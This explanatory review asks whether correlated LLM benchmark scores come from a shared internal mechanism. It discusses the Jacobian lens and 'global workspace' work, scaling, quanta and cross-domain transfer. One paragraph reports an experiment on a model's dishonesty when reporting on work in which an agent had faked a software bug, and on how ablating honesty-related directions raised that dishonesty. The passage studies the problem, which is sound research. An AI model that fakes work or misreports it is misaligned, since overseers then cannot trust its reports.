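No candidate clearly passes all three tests. The experiments can't settle the last column, because they mostly replaced or removed components instead of making them slightly better or worse. A component can also seem important because it passes on or amplifies a signal from earlier layers, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Weight Patching* (2026). Improving such a component might achieve little if the signal it received were no better.

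The table leaves out covariation because the studies compare tasks within a model, not how well the same mechanism works in stronger and weaker models. Thomson's rule for dice still gives a rough check on whether shared neurons could explain the correlations between benchmark scores. Under this rule, the expected correlation between two tests with the same number of elements is the fraction of elements they share. The neurons that Han and colleagues identified would therefore give correlations of about 0.23 within a domain and 0.06 across domains, far below the 0.79 and 0.68 that Epoch AI found for benchmarks within and across categories.

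The calculation assumes that each neuron varies independently from model to model, which is surely wrong. Better training probably improves many separate neurons at once, as the bigger budget did for the ten specialists, so correlations could be high even if tasks share hardly any neurons. The correlations could also come from general components that paired prompts fail to detect. But the overlap among these top neurons is much too small to explain the general factor by itself.

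## A shared workspace for reasoning

Different kinds of tasks rely mostly on different neurons, but the tasks could still share a mechanism, a set of directions in the residual stream that those neurons use to exchange results. Suppose a model has to work out that an animal is a spider before it can give the number of legs. If it always represents "spider" as the same direction, one group of neurons can write it to the residual stream and many others can read it, whatever the task.

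*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mechanism in three of Anthropic's Claude models from late 2025. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes work separately but can all read a small shared workspace. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

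In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests why a model might develop a workspace. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the link to basketball whether or not the text goes on to mention his sport. Many later steps might need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in one standard form that they can all use.

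### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues look for directions that make the model more likely to write particular words, now or later. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, has four steps:

1. Take a token's vector at some layer, change one of its numbers very slightly, and record how much each number in the final layer's vector changes, both at that token and at every later one.
2. Repeat this for every number in the vector. The results form a table of sensitivities called a *Jacobian*.
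3. Average these tables over all positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This removes effects peculiar to one passage and leaves what the activity usually makes the model more likely to write.
4. Multiply the average by *W*, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every possible next token.

If *J* is the average table for a layer and *h* is a vector at that layer, then

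scores for all tokens = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before it chooses a token. The method gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector that points strongly along the "spider" direction makes the model more disposed to write "spider" at some point, although it may never do so. An older method, the *logit lens*, skips the first three steps and treats every layer's vector as if it were the last. It finds much of the same content in later layers but does worse in earlier ones.

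There are more tokens than numbers in the vector, so a large enough mixture of these directions could reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only what a few directions, mixed with positive weights, can reproduce. They call this the *J-space* and treat it as an approximation to the model's real workspace. To estimate how many directions are active at once, they added directions until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activity. The first third of the layers had almost no readable content, and the last few mainly showed the next token.

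Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When every word was an animal, nearly all 80 animals on the list were present after the model had read the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet, because the directions were jointly representing the category.

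### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swap the amounts of two of them. If the activity contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", they change it to 1 and 5 and leave everything else unchanged. The model then completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8, although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

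Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "ant" direction simply contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

In a second check, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for concepts without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. So the small part that the lens can read has most of the effect on the answer.

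For a general mechanism, it matters more whether different operations can use the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. They tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each kind. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps worked for countries and none of the 48 worked for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

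Larger numbers can pass through the J-space. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 first reaches 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made the answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. Replacing 42 with 63 favoured 70 (63 + 7), so the effect of 63 depended on which step used it. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

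Much other processing also takes place outside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, but kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, swapping the length of a line of text changed the model's answer when they asked for the number of characters, but had no effect on where the model broke the line, which depends on the same count.

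The network's weights also suggest that many components use these directions. In the middle layers, a block of neurons amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of lens directions and neighbouring neurons' directions. The best match was a lens direction for 60 to 65% of neurons in the middle layers, compared with about 15% in earlier layers.

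### Removing the workspace

If the workspace is an internal general factor, removing it should harm nearly every kind of task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks while removing the ten most active lens directions at every token, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They spared directions for words the model was already likely to write next, to disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words.

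| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even with the widest range | MMLU, judging sentiment, extracting answers from a text, finding the odd one out, judging whether sentences are grammatical |
| Scores well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, translation, analogies, summarising, trivia, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller loss when the model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly | School mathematics, tested both ways |

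With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The losses cover several kinds of task, so the workspace causally affects a wider range of tasks than any of the domain-specific neuron groups. Written-out mathematics held up fairly well even though it also requires a long answer, so the pattern doesn't look like general damage or small errors building up over long answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model no longer has to hold intermediate steps in the workspace once it has written them down.

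Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as more automatic. This fits judging sentiment, but it is less obvious why trivia should need the workspace when MMLU doesn't. One difference is that MMLU lists the possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the workspace would then be true by definition, and the only finding would be which tasks those are.

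MMLU is the most important item on that list. Most of its subjects had loadings above 0.9 in Ilić's analysis, so an MMLU score is close to a direct measure of the statistical general factor, at least in that battery. Yet Sonnet 4.5 does about as well on MMLU without these directions. Whatever gives one model a higher MMLU score than another must therefore work largely without the part of the workspace that the lens can find, which means the workspace and the statistical factor are different things.

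This conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. First, the lens has directions only for single tokens, so the ablation may have left in place the longer technical terms that are common in MMLU. But the same ablation ruined performance on trivia and translation, so the leftover content would have to be unusually helpful for MMLU. Second, the workspace may help a model learn facts during training but no longer be needed once the model knows them. Then a better workspace could produce higher MMLU scores even though removing it afterwards doesn't lower them. Frontal damage in people may spare vocabulary for the same reason.

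Score tables could provide a more complete test. If the workspace produced the statistical factor, the ablation should reduce performance most on the tasks with the highest loadings. Checking this would require loadings for all fourteen tasks from one large set of models, and the published factor analyses omit most of these tasks.

The results fit the process-overlap account better than a single general ability, because the workspace looks like a limited resource that many demanding tasks share and easier ones don't need. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and do a sum while copying a sentence, the concept and the sum rarely appeared in the lens at the same token, and the answer to the sum appeared strongly in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

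### Replications and objections

Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The experiments on different languages and on correcting typos worked, but those on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because of experimental error.

The result for two-step questions is more troubling, because in Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This could happen if the model never took two separate steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the questions were probably too easy and finds the timing evidence from Claude convincing. Still,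 the replication is better evidence that a shared set of readable directions exists than that those directions play a role in reasoning.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* is weaker evidence against Gurnee and colleagues' paper than the post's title suggests. It compares how well the Jacobian lens and the logit lens predict upcoming tokens in two small GPT-2 models, and the Jacobian lens does worse at every layer of the smaller one. But Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token. They designed it to find intermediate concepts, and the GPT-2 experiments didn't test whether it does.

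The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, quoted in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, objects that the paper's definition of a workspace drops most of the original theory's requirements and keeps mainly those that come naturally with the ability to report something. This is a fair criticism of the name. But the swaps also changed answers to questions in which the model never reported the swapped concept, and that result matters to the question of whether there is a general mechanism, whatever it is called.

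Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they are related, so its words alone can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Some of its readings also make no sense to people. The researchers don't know how information gets into the workspace, and a mechanism that selects what enters could be as general as the workspace itself.

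### Directions that switch on reasoning

A second group of candidates comes from comparing *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with *thinking models*, which were trained further to reason at length before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps in thinking models' reasoning into types and found a direction in the base model that produces each type. They then had the base model write the solution, adding the matching direction whenever the thinking model's activity indicated that a step of that type was due. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematics problems, without changing the base model's weights and while intervening at only 12% of tokens.

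The paper concludes that a base model already has most of the skills and that later training teaches it when to use them. The experiment supports the first claim well, since adding a direction could hardly teach the model algebra. But the thinking model determined when the directions were added, and knowing when to check a result or try another approach may be a large part of being good at mathematics. Both benchmarks were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show that the same directions help in other subjects.

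Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a sign that training does add something. They identified a direction in a base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a thinking model built from the same base. The thinking model then backtracked more often, abandoning one line of reasoning for another. Adding the direction to the base model didn't have this effect. The extra training apparently added a mechanism that responds by backtracking to a direction the base model already had.

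Very small changes to the weights can also have large effects. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), Ward, Riechers and Shai trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason while allowing only the simplest kind of change to each weight matrix, one that reads from a single direction and writes to another. The trained model reached 73 to 90% of the performance of a model in which all the weights could change freely. A change this small can hold little new knowledge, which again suggests that it mostly draws on abilities the model already has.

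Unlike ablation, these methods can raise a finished model's scores, so they are the best evidence so far for the fourth test, being more than infrastructure, although mainly for mathematics and similar problems. They may also work partly by reducing the load on the workspace, since a model that writes out its steps has less to hold internally. But if the directions mostly call on existing skills, they explain only why a model does better with reasoning switched on, not why one base model has better skills than another.

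### Does a better model have a better workspace?

The workspace passes the test of shared use for many kinds of question and partly passes the test of causal breadth. It does better than massive activations on the fourth test because its contents change with the question and help determine the answer. Nobody has shown that a slightly better workspace would make a model slightly better at many tasks.

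The closest experiment changed the workspace's contents, not its quality. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when somebody interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 and made words such as "honestly" more active in its J-space. Removing 176 of the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. Changing the workspace's contents can therefore improve a model's behaviour, but honesty in such reports doesn't measure general ability.

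Covariation is the weakest point. Swaps worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in the two larger models, and larger models were also better at holding a concept in mind on request. But the comparison covers only three models, and Opus 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the swaps. Swap success is also a poor measure of the workspace, because it depends on the model knowing the new answer. A model that doesn't know how many legs an ant has will fail the spider test however good its workspace is. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace changes with model size or when it forms during pretraining.

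Better measures would rely only on a model's internals, such as how many directions are active at once or how strongly later layers amplify them. Researchers could take these measurements in many models, since Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, provides lenses for 36 models. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 stages of that model's training, but has the full tables only for the last stage. If the measurements rose with scores on a broad set of tasks, the next step would be to strengthen the workspace in a weaker model.

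## What makes one model better than another across tasks

Nobody has measured the workspace in enough models to apply the covariation test. Another approach is therefore to find out what differs between strong and weak models, and whether the difference works through one mechanism or many separate improvements.

Epoch AI describes two worlds we might be living in. In the *deep* world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the *contingent* world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. A precedent for the deep world is that early large language models trained on ordinary web text quickly overtook systems built for particular language tasks, while a precedent for the contingent world is AlphaGo, which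 was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. A new model beats its predecessor on every test in the deep world because its one underlying ability has improved, and in the contingent world because its developer paid for improvements in every area. The difference should show when a developer neglects an area. Epoch AI counts "Claudiness" as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries also fits the contingent world, although they might spend the money even if that training improved everything else too. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks, but outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model because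 they don't know what it was trained on.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that broad competence doesn't require an underlying "intelligence". An engineer could train a robot for handball, badminton and polo by improving its average performance across the three, without assuming that it has "athletic intelligence". The example shows that a general mechanism isn't logically necessary, but training might still produce one.

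### Compute and pretraining loss

An obvious common cause is *compute*, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. It is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models trained in much the same way at different sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and within a family it followed a simple rule:

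general score = *a* + *b* × log(compute)

The rule accounted for more than 90% of the variation within a family. The values of *a* and *b* differed between families because some training recipes produce more capable models with the same compute.

Size alone is a much poorer predictor. When Kearns pooled models from many families, the number of weights explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor and between 12% and 52% of the variance on individual tasks. The number of weights doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on or how good the training method was.

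*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on one collection of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 datasets, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

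On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The shared threshold could mean that a single ability emerged at that point, but the coincidence is less striking because the two mathematics sets contain the same problems in translation, and Du and colleagues suggest that all four datasets are simply harder than the rest. If there was such an ability, it wasn't the ability to handle multiple-choice questions, because the mathematics problems have no options and scores on a multiple-choice reading test improved from the start.

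Other studies found a looser connection between loss and scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that larger models can do better than smaller ones with the same loss. That study includes models whose loss had almost stopped falling, a stage that large language models don't usually reach in pretraining. Among models with equal loss, the better ones were in flatter regions of the loss landscape, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less.

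Even a perfect correlation with loss wouldn't identify a mechanism. Loss is an average over every kind of text, so it falls when a model gets better at chemistry, French or closing brackets. The same fall could come from one general improvement or from many small ones.

### Training text

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examines what determines the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). As a model improved, its two losses followed a smooth curve. Changing the model's size, its training settings, or even its architecture, from a transformer to the very different Mamba, barely changed the curve. Changing the training text produced a different curve.

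A model's training text therefore largely determines which benchmarks it does relatively well on, and compute determines how far along the curve it gets. If most developers train on similar text, their models will follow similar curves, and whichever is further along will tend to be better at everything. The results for Mamba are also evidence against a general mechanism unique to transformers. But the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million weights, and several of the benchmarks test common sense, so the result may not hold for difficult reasoning.

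Different abilities may also depend on different resources. The *ADeLe* project rates questions by the abilities they require. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports the project's finding that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, but its reasoning does not. A developer with a larger budget can improve both knowledge and reasoning, so the two would still correlate across models.

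### Do better models become more alike inside?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from text and others from images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but a dispute over how to measure similarity has since narrowed the claim.

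Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two properties of large models inflate the usual similarity scores:

- **Width**, the number of values in each vector. One popular measure, *centred kernel alignment*, compares the overall arrangement of two models' vectors. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated random vectors score about 0.09 if they have 100 values each and about 0.5 if they have 1,000.
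- **Depth**, the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs, so that one model's vector for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's vector for a sentence about trains. They counted only similarity well above what the shuffled pairs produced. The trend in overall similarity then largely disappeared, but the models still agreed about neighbours, meaning which inputs have the vectors closest to that of a given input. Width hardly affects this measure. With ten neighbours per input and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would agree on only about 1% of the neighbours.

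*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger models agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of the first paper's correction, showing that the way it handles the best match over many layers can make the trend in overall similarity disappear. Whether models converge overall therefore remains an open question.

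Agreement between models about which inputs are similar is only weak evidence for an internal general factor. Two students who learn more zoology will agree more about which animals are alike, without necessarily getting better at mathematics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. That shared model could consist of many separate pieces of knowledge.

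### Many small units of knowledge

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, which they call *quanta*. A model has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most frequently used units first. Suppose that the share of tokens needing the *k*th unit is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), where α is a positive number, and that each missing unit costs the same whenever it is needed. A model that has learned the first *n* units still does badly on tokens that need the others. Adding up those tokens gives

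avoidable loss ∝ Σ 1/*k*^(1+α) over all *k* > *n*, which is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α

If α were 1, learning twice as many units would halve the avoidable loss. The total loss falls smoothly, as it does in real models, even though each ability appears suddenly.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains how resources limit *n*. A larger model has room for more skills, and more text contains more of the rare ones, but repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. On this view, more resources raise scores in every subject by raising *n*.

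For example, suppose there are 1,000 units. A history test needs units 5, 15, 25 and so on, while a chemistry test needs units 10, 20, 30 and so on, so the tests have no units in common. A model that has learned the first 400 units has 40 of the 100 needed for each test, and a model that has learned the first 700 has 70. Across models that differ only in how many units they have learned, the two scores correlate perfectly.

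Like Thomson's sampling account, the quanta account produces a general factor without a general mechanism, and in both, removing a few units would hardly affect most tests. But tests can correlate without sharing any quanta, because models learn quanta in a fixed order. Thomson's elements vary independently, so his account requires two tests to share some elements if they are to correlate. The fixed order could explain why benchmark scores correlate much more strongly than we would expect from the small overlap between tasks' top neurons.

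Some units might still be useful in every subject. They would be among the most frequently used, so a model would learn them early. All strong models would then have them, so the differences between strong models would come almost entirely from rarer and narrower units rather than these general ones.

The evidence for quanta is limited. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory's predictions on toy datasets, but call their results for language models tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls as training continues. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) attributes a strict learning order to the theory, but that order can't be the same for every developer. More code in the training text makes programming units more frequent, so a model should learn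 them earlier. Such differences could produce small extra factors such as Claudiness.

### Does training in one subject improve others?

Training a model on a single subject is a more direct way to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Successful training on mathematics should also improve science, programming and conversation in the deep world, but only mathematics in the contingent world.

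Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems in three ways. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the other two to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, one using solutions with long reasoning and the other using solutions without it.

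| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
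| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model did better on every test, with gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming. Training it to imitate long reasoning raised the mathematics competition score almost as much, but made programming, instruction following and conversation worse. A large improvement in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement elsewhere, although we would expect it to if one ability lay behind all the scores. Huan and colleagues also examined over 20 published reasoning models, and most of those that succeeded in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains.

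The biggest gain, in planning, probably doesn't come from transfer of mathematical ability. The version in the last column barely improved at competition mathematics, yet its planning score rose the most. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so all three methods may just have taught it to give an answer the test could mark. The planning test also dominates the paper's overall measure of transfer, which averages relative gains, and accounts for almost nine tenths of the reinforcement-learning version's gain in reasoning outside mathematics. The science and programming results are better evidence of transfer, but a version rewarded only for well-formed answers would have been a useful comparison.

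Huan and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's better transfer to its smaller effect on the model's internal activity, but the size of that effect doesn't explain the difference. In mathematics, the average shift was smaller, at 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation with long reasoning. On tests that need little reasoning, however, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, although average scores rose after reinforcement learning and fell by more than half after imitation. A more useful clue is that reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of words such as "But" and "So", which suggests that the model learned a way of working through problems more than new mathematics.

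Reinforcement learning in other subjects also transfers unevenly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics improved with training on any of the four, and science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles each improved mainly with training on the same kind of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that mathematics, code and science gained from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little. Even in mathematics and code, scores on the hardest benchmarks rose much less.

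The second study's explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model a lot of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning drew it out. If so, training on logic improves mathematics by helping the model use the mathematics it already knows. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games did poorly at the games, but its algebra scores rose by 21.8%. This fits the explanation well, because the gain is unlikely to have come from a skill at games that the model never acquired. In the same study, training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%.

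Results on transfer between subjects are mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but may have hindered coding, whereas coding improved in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Transfer within a subject seems more dependable. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims improved its scores on other mathematics benchmarks when the training used reinforcement learning, but not when it used imitation.

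Transfer is too common in these results to fit a purely contingent world and too patchy to fit a deep one. A way of working that helps wherever the model already has the knowledge would explain most of the pattern and fit the process-overlap account. The mutualism account also predicts transfer, but mainly because learning one skill helps the model learn another. These experiments aren't a good test of that account, because nearly all of them begin after pretraining, when the model has already learned most of its skills.

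### How one capability may feed another

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) tries to work out which abilities influence which others, using published scores. The scores cover six benchmarks and over 1,500 models, most of them versions of a few base models that other developers had trained further. A better base model raises many scores at once, which can make unrelated abilities look connected, so Jin and colleagues compared each model only with others built on the same base. They then looked for factors that influence one another in the same order whichever base the models came from.

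For four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, one study found a chain of three factors in which general problem-solving influences instruction following, which influences advanced mathematics. The general factor was closely related to the compute used in pretraining and changed only modestly with later training. Among models with the same base, the study's published weights imply that the general factor accounts for only 14% to 38% of the variance in instruction following.

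An experiment gave partial support to the second link. Jin and colleagues trained four base models on about 500 examples of following instructions.

| Base model | Instruction following, before → after | Advanced mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

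Mathematics scores improved a little in the two Qwen models and not at all in the others. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such gains may come from following the required answer format rather than from better mathematics. The link from general ability, the supposed cause at the top of the chain, is weaker still, because that factor depends on which models are in the sample. When they added two more base models, the first factor changed from general ability to a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

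### Common causes outside and inside the model

Much of the statistical general factor comes from causes outside the model. Compute predicts a model's score on the factor very well within a model family, and the training text and recipe probably explain much of the difference between families. The correlations that remain after adjusting for size could therefore also come from outside causes.

Outside causes such as compute have to act through something inside the model, so we can't split the factor into percentages for outside and inside causes. Compute could strengthen one mechanism that serves every task, or it could produce thousands of unrelated improvements. The low overlap between neurons and the uneven transfer between subjects make it more likely that most of the factor comes from unrelated improvements. The strongest candidate for a shared mechanism is still the ability to reason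 at length, but it mainly separates models trained to reason from models that weren't.

Du and colleagues found that among models trained on the same text with the same design, scores depended almost entirely on loss. The strength of any general mechanism, such as the workspace, would therefore have to increase in step with falling loss. Comparing these models can't show whether the mechanism or the many other improvements that accompany lower loss raised the scores. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure and strengthen the workspace in models with equal loss but different training text or recipes.

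## What a general factor would mean for evaluating models

Evaluators already rely on the statistical general factor, whatever causes it, when they combine a model's benchmark scores into a capability index. The correlations observed so far are enough for some uses of an index, but others require something inside the models to keep producing those correlations on new kinds of task.

### How a capability index works

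The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have taken only some of them. A plain average would favour a model that happened to take the easy ones, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.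 ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal ability better, but over a narrower range of ability.

Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. When models are tested on the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and chains of such comparisons link models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists these comparisons among the index's advantages.

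The scores don't determine the ability scale's zero point or units. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two models at 130 and 150 and places the rest relative to them.

| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 (November 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 (November 2026) |
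| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 (October 2026) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 (October 2026) |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) |

The November values come from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the October values come from an earlier issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

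Between the two issues, Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible abilities for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty. Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1.

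### Predicting a score and reading the gap

Turning the formula around gives the ability that a single score implies:

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

Suppose a new model scores 80% on WeirdML and 94% on ARC-AGI:

- WeirdML: 145.4 + ln(0.80 / 0.20) / 0.08 = 162.7
- ARC-AGI: 145.4 + ln(0.94 / 0.06) / 0.21 = 158.5

If both benchmarks are equally noisy, Epoch AI's assumptions imply weights proportional to *α*² × score × (1 − score). ARC-AGI then gets 71% of the weight because its slope is steeper, and the combined estimate is 159.7. If scores typically stray by 10 percentage points from the middle of each curve, the standard error of that estimate is about 3.4 index points.

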